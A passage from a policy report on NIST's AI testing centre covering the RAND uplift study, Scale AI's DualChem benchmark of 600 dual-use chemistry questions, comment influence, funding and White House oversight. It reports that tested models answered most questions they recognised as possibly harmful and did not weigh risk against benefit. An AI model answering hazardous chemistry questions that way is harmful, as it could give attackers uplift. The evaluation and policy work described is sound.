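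Politico reported only a planned award, so the episode can't show what RAND would have done with the money. But RAND's research reached the Generative AI Profile by another route. NIST relied on outside studies for its statement that LLMs gave little more help with biological attacks than a search engine, and the profile's reference list includes one by RAND. In that study, small teams spent several weeks planning an attack, some with an LLM and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts rated the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND had published early results in October 2023, before the government announced the institute.

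The study helps separate the two complaints. RAND published a reassuring result, along with its method, which is some evidence against the fear that researchers close to the AI safety movement would exaggerate the danger. But the study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate effect, and a statement in national guidance rested on a handful of such studies. NIST limited the statement to the models of that time. With money for its own trial, it could have checked or updated the result.

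The complaint about competition is valid even if RAND's work is good. If NIST picks a partner privately, even a good study will look like a favour. An open call takes more staff time, a real burden for a small office, but NIST could publish a one-page notice with the question, the funding available and the criteria for judging proposals. Zoe Lofgren, one of the letter's signatories, expects to lead the Science Committee in the new Congress, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), so NIST may hear the complaint again.

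### DualChem, a benchmark that a company built

An agency can also get a company to build a test. Scale AI, which sells testing services and training data to governments and AI developers, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025. Such agreements let a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner. The first result, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm.

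According to Scale's head of policy, the company asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then put together questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, the steps for synthesising a protein may lead to a useful material or a dangerous one.

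Scale tested about 30 advanced models:

- They were right about 50% of the time in general, and the best reached about 67%.
- Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings.
- When they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they still answered in most cases.
- Their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low.

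With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Chance could therefore explain a three-point gap between two leading models, but not the gap between the best models and the typical one.

The accuracy scores are hard to interpret as a measure of danger. A Scale researcher told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from an LLM. But the benchmark tests models, and the laboratory trial showed that model scores can be poor predictors of what novices achieve. DualChem can therefore help the government decide which models to study further, though estimating uplift would still require studying people who use them. The finding about refusals is more directly useful because it describes what the models do, and a developer could act on it by training a model to weigh an answer's risk against its benefit.

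Scale also has a commercial interest in this work. Its policy chief told FedScoop that the company could build such tests "over and over again" for any field the government cares about. In June 2025, four months after the agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale. Meta develops its own models, so a company partly owned by one developer now helps to write tests for that developer and its competitors. The government could deal with this by having its own experts choose the final questions and a second contractor rerun the tests.

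Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't inflate their scores by training on them. This also stops outside chemists from checking the questions, which is close to the secrecy the House members complained about. NIST can check them for the public if it has enough chemists with time to do so.

### From a comment to the final text

NIST asked for comments on its draft of the Generative AI Profile in April 2024 and published the final version in July. GovAI wrote to NIST before the draft came out and again in response to it, so readers can compare its suggestions with the final text.

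| GovAI's suggestion | What the final Profile contains |
|---|---|
| Sort the suggested actions by the maturity of the organisation | One list for everyone, though NIST cut it from more than 400 actions to just over 200 |
| Decide in advance which test results would indicate unacceptable risk | Minimum performance thresholds for approving a release, under GOVERN 1.3; the organisation chooses the values |
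| Produce quantitative or semi-quantitative risk estimates for major decisions | No suggested actions under MANAGE 1.1, the subcategory on whether to go ahead |

The pattern fits the idea that a busy agency prefers text it can use at once. A threshold for release takes one sentence and fits under an existing subcategory. Sorting 400 actions by maturity would have required NIST to define the levels, place every action and defend its choices within about three months. Cutting the list was quicker and also helped small organisations.

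But the comparison can't show that GovAI caused any of this. The Berkeley profile had also recommended go/no-go decisions before release, engineers have used that term for decades, and NIST's staff could have thought of thresholds on their own. NIST may also have rejected the maturity levels on their merits, because an organisation new to AI can still run a dangerous system and would then need more than the beginner's steps.

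Outsiders have more influence when they help draft the text than when they comment on it. Patrick Hall, for example, helped write both the final Profile and the templates based on its draft, so the two documents influenced each other. His involvement brought practical experience into the Profile, while people with different experience could only send comment letters.

NIST's response to the Princeton researchers' request for repeated runs in its benchmark guidance will be a cleaner test. The change would be small, and the evidence for it is good. If the final version still treats repeated runs as optional, NIST should explain why. It could publish a table listing each main suggestion with its decision and the reason. Standards committees routinely keep such tables for their members.

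### The topics that leaders choose

The centre's leaders can also steer research by choosing its subjects. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre: spreading the use of AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Research on secure deployment would help the energy supplier with prompt injection, but none of the five areas is about confabulated benefits advice or reviewers who stop reading.

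A shift in priorities can end a line of work as well as start one. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also led to the revision of the framework, directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, as appropriate, to publish the results. In August 2026, Khanna complained that the centre's latest reports no longer included findings on this subject. An outside researcher with a good test of political bias in Chinese models would have found the agency eager for it in 2025, and perhaps less interested in the same test a year later.

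Leaders' priorities only partly shape NIST's guidance, and they seem to affect new tests of models more than guidance in general. The centre's staff wrote the report on monitoring, whose scheme gives human factors and large-scale social effects as much space as security. Other parts of NIST have their own AI programmes and most of the $55 million.

### Expertise or access

This arrangement is arguably sensible. NIST doesn't employ enough chemists, bankers or nurses to know how AI fails in every trade, and hiring them would be wasteful. Companies see faults in operation that no government laboratory would think to look for. Some developers also want the centre to be a stronger tester. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI asked policymakers to give it more money and support.

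The less favourable view is that most comments in an open process come from people with the time and resources to take part. In early December 2026, the drafts on attacks and on uplift studies were open for comment, and the draft of version 2.0 of the framework was about to follow. If a careful response takes a specialist 40 hours, responding to all three would take three working weeks. A large developer has a policy department for this, while the county benefits office has 50 caseworkers and a queue of applicants. The applicants may never learn that NIST asked for comments.

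Companies also have a more regular channel. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and collaborative research. The centre needs this contact because it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. But the contact also means that its staff hear about developers' difficulties far more often than about those of small deployers.

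Both views can be right about different subjects. It matters little who sends comments when everyone wants the same thing, as with names for types of attack, but it matters a lot when their interests differ. For example, developers and deployers each benefit if the other has to investigate an incident, so guidance on dividing that work will depend on who took part in writing it.

NIST could correct some of this cheaply. Paying 20 small deployers and community groups $5,000 each to review a draft would cost $100,000, or 1% of the centre's budget. NIST could then compare comments from people who rarely write to a federal agency with the ones it usually gets.

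### More money, a foundation or a new law

The simplest remedy is a larger appropriation. Two proposals in Congress would raise the centre's budget, by very different amounts.

| Budget | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's appropriation | $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| The same, with the federal loan | $15 million | For two years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | A House committee considered it in June 2026 |
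| Britain's AISI | $80 million to $90 million | Implied by press comparisons |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

According to Transformer, lawmakers wanted the AI Security and Innovation Act to authorise closer to $100 million, but a House rule held them to the $20 million limit that the Appropriations Committee had set. Even when a law authorises a sum, appropriators decide each year how much of it to provide, and they may provide none.

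The AI Security and Innovation Act would also write the centre's duties into law, making it harder for an administration to close it quietly. Some lawmakers want to go further and move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would keep it within the Commerce Department and have it license independent auditors. Leading developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow their advice. A separate agency might have more influence in the government. But the people who test models would then work less closely with the people who write NIST's guidance, unless the law required them to share results.

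Private donations could also fund NIST's work. Members of both parties have proposed a foundation to raise them, like the one that supports the National Institutes of Health (NIH). But in 2018 the NIH cancelled a $100 million trial on moderate drinking after finding that its staff had sought money from the alcohol industry, which had agreed to pay most of the cost through the foundation. A NIST foundation that accepted money from AI developers for tests of their own products would face the same suspicion of industry influence. It could reduce the problem by accepting only donations that aren't tied to a topic and by keeping donors' names from the researchers until they had published.

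The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. It notes that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the developers or by contractors they selected. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. If the clearinghouse assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund, they could report unfavourable results and still get work.

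NIST has long experience with a related system, in which makers of encryption products pay accredited private laboratories to test the products against NIST's standard, and government staff review the laboratories' reports. This lets a small staff oversee many products, but manufacturers have at times waited more than a year for the review, and an AI model could be obsolete by then. The laboratories also have a detailed standard to test against, but nobody has written one for a safe LLM assistant. A clearinghouse would therefore work first for narrow properties, such as whether a lookup tool withholds other customers' records.

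### Closer to the White House

The centre's position in the government is also in dispute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, roughly two months before the pause in publication.

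Supporters argue that the centre needs to be close to where decisions are made. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move, and Transformer's account of the summer offers some support for this. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the government blocked them, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Closer ties could give its findings more influence and perhaps bring in more money.

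Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the administration or the technology industry. They have not identified an altered report, and the pause in publication makes one harder to detect. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House also declined in November to release key documents on its voluntary AI testing framework, although it had reached an agreement in September with a non-profit that had sued for information.

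Politicians in both parties want the centre to publish its research. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let it do so "to the extent possible". Budd supports a strong role for the National Security Agency, but argues that open findings help later researchers and let companies avoid unsafe models. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. The centre could withhold those details and still publish the model's name, the method, the overall score and the date.

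For a deployer such as the energy supplier, a centre that published its methods and scores would be more useful than an independent one that published nothing, even if the first answered to the White House.

### Research that a small agency can use

NIST's staff can most easily use an outside study that answers a question they already have. The centre has published a first list of open questions in AI measurement, so researchers can see what NIST needs before they apply for a grant. Costs also fall when several governments share the work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes one such effort, in which the centre works with other governments on automated tests.

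*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is an example of research that can save an agency money. The RAND team used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. If every recent model answers the same 400 of a benchmark's 600 questions correctly, an agency could run only the other 200, at about a third of the cost, and rank those models in the same order.

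NIST also has to be able to check the work. Researchers can help by sharing their data and code, or by giving NIST private access where publication would spoil a test. They should disclose who paid them, name the model versions and say what would make the result out of date. Otherwise a NIST scientist has to spend weeks finding out whether a study is sound, and may reasonably choose a weaker but better documented one.

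Research is also more likely to shape the guidance if it comes with wording that NIST can use. Suppose a university tests whether 300 caseworkers in six benefits offices catch planted errors. A 60-page paper on its own might go unread at NIST, so the university could add a one-page note with a proposed action for MEASURE 2.3, the number of errors that caseworkers caught with and without the safeguard, the margin of error, the extra minutes per interview and a link to the data. NIST's staff could then rerun the analysis in a day and put the action into the next draft, where other offices could object to it.
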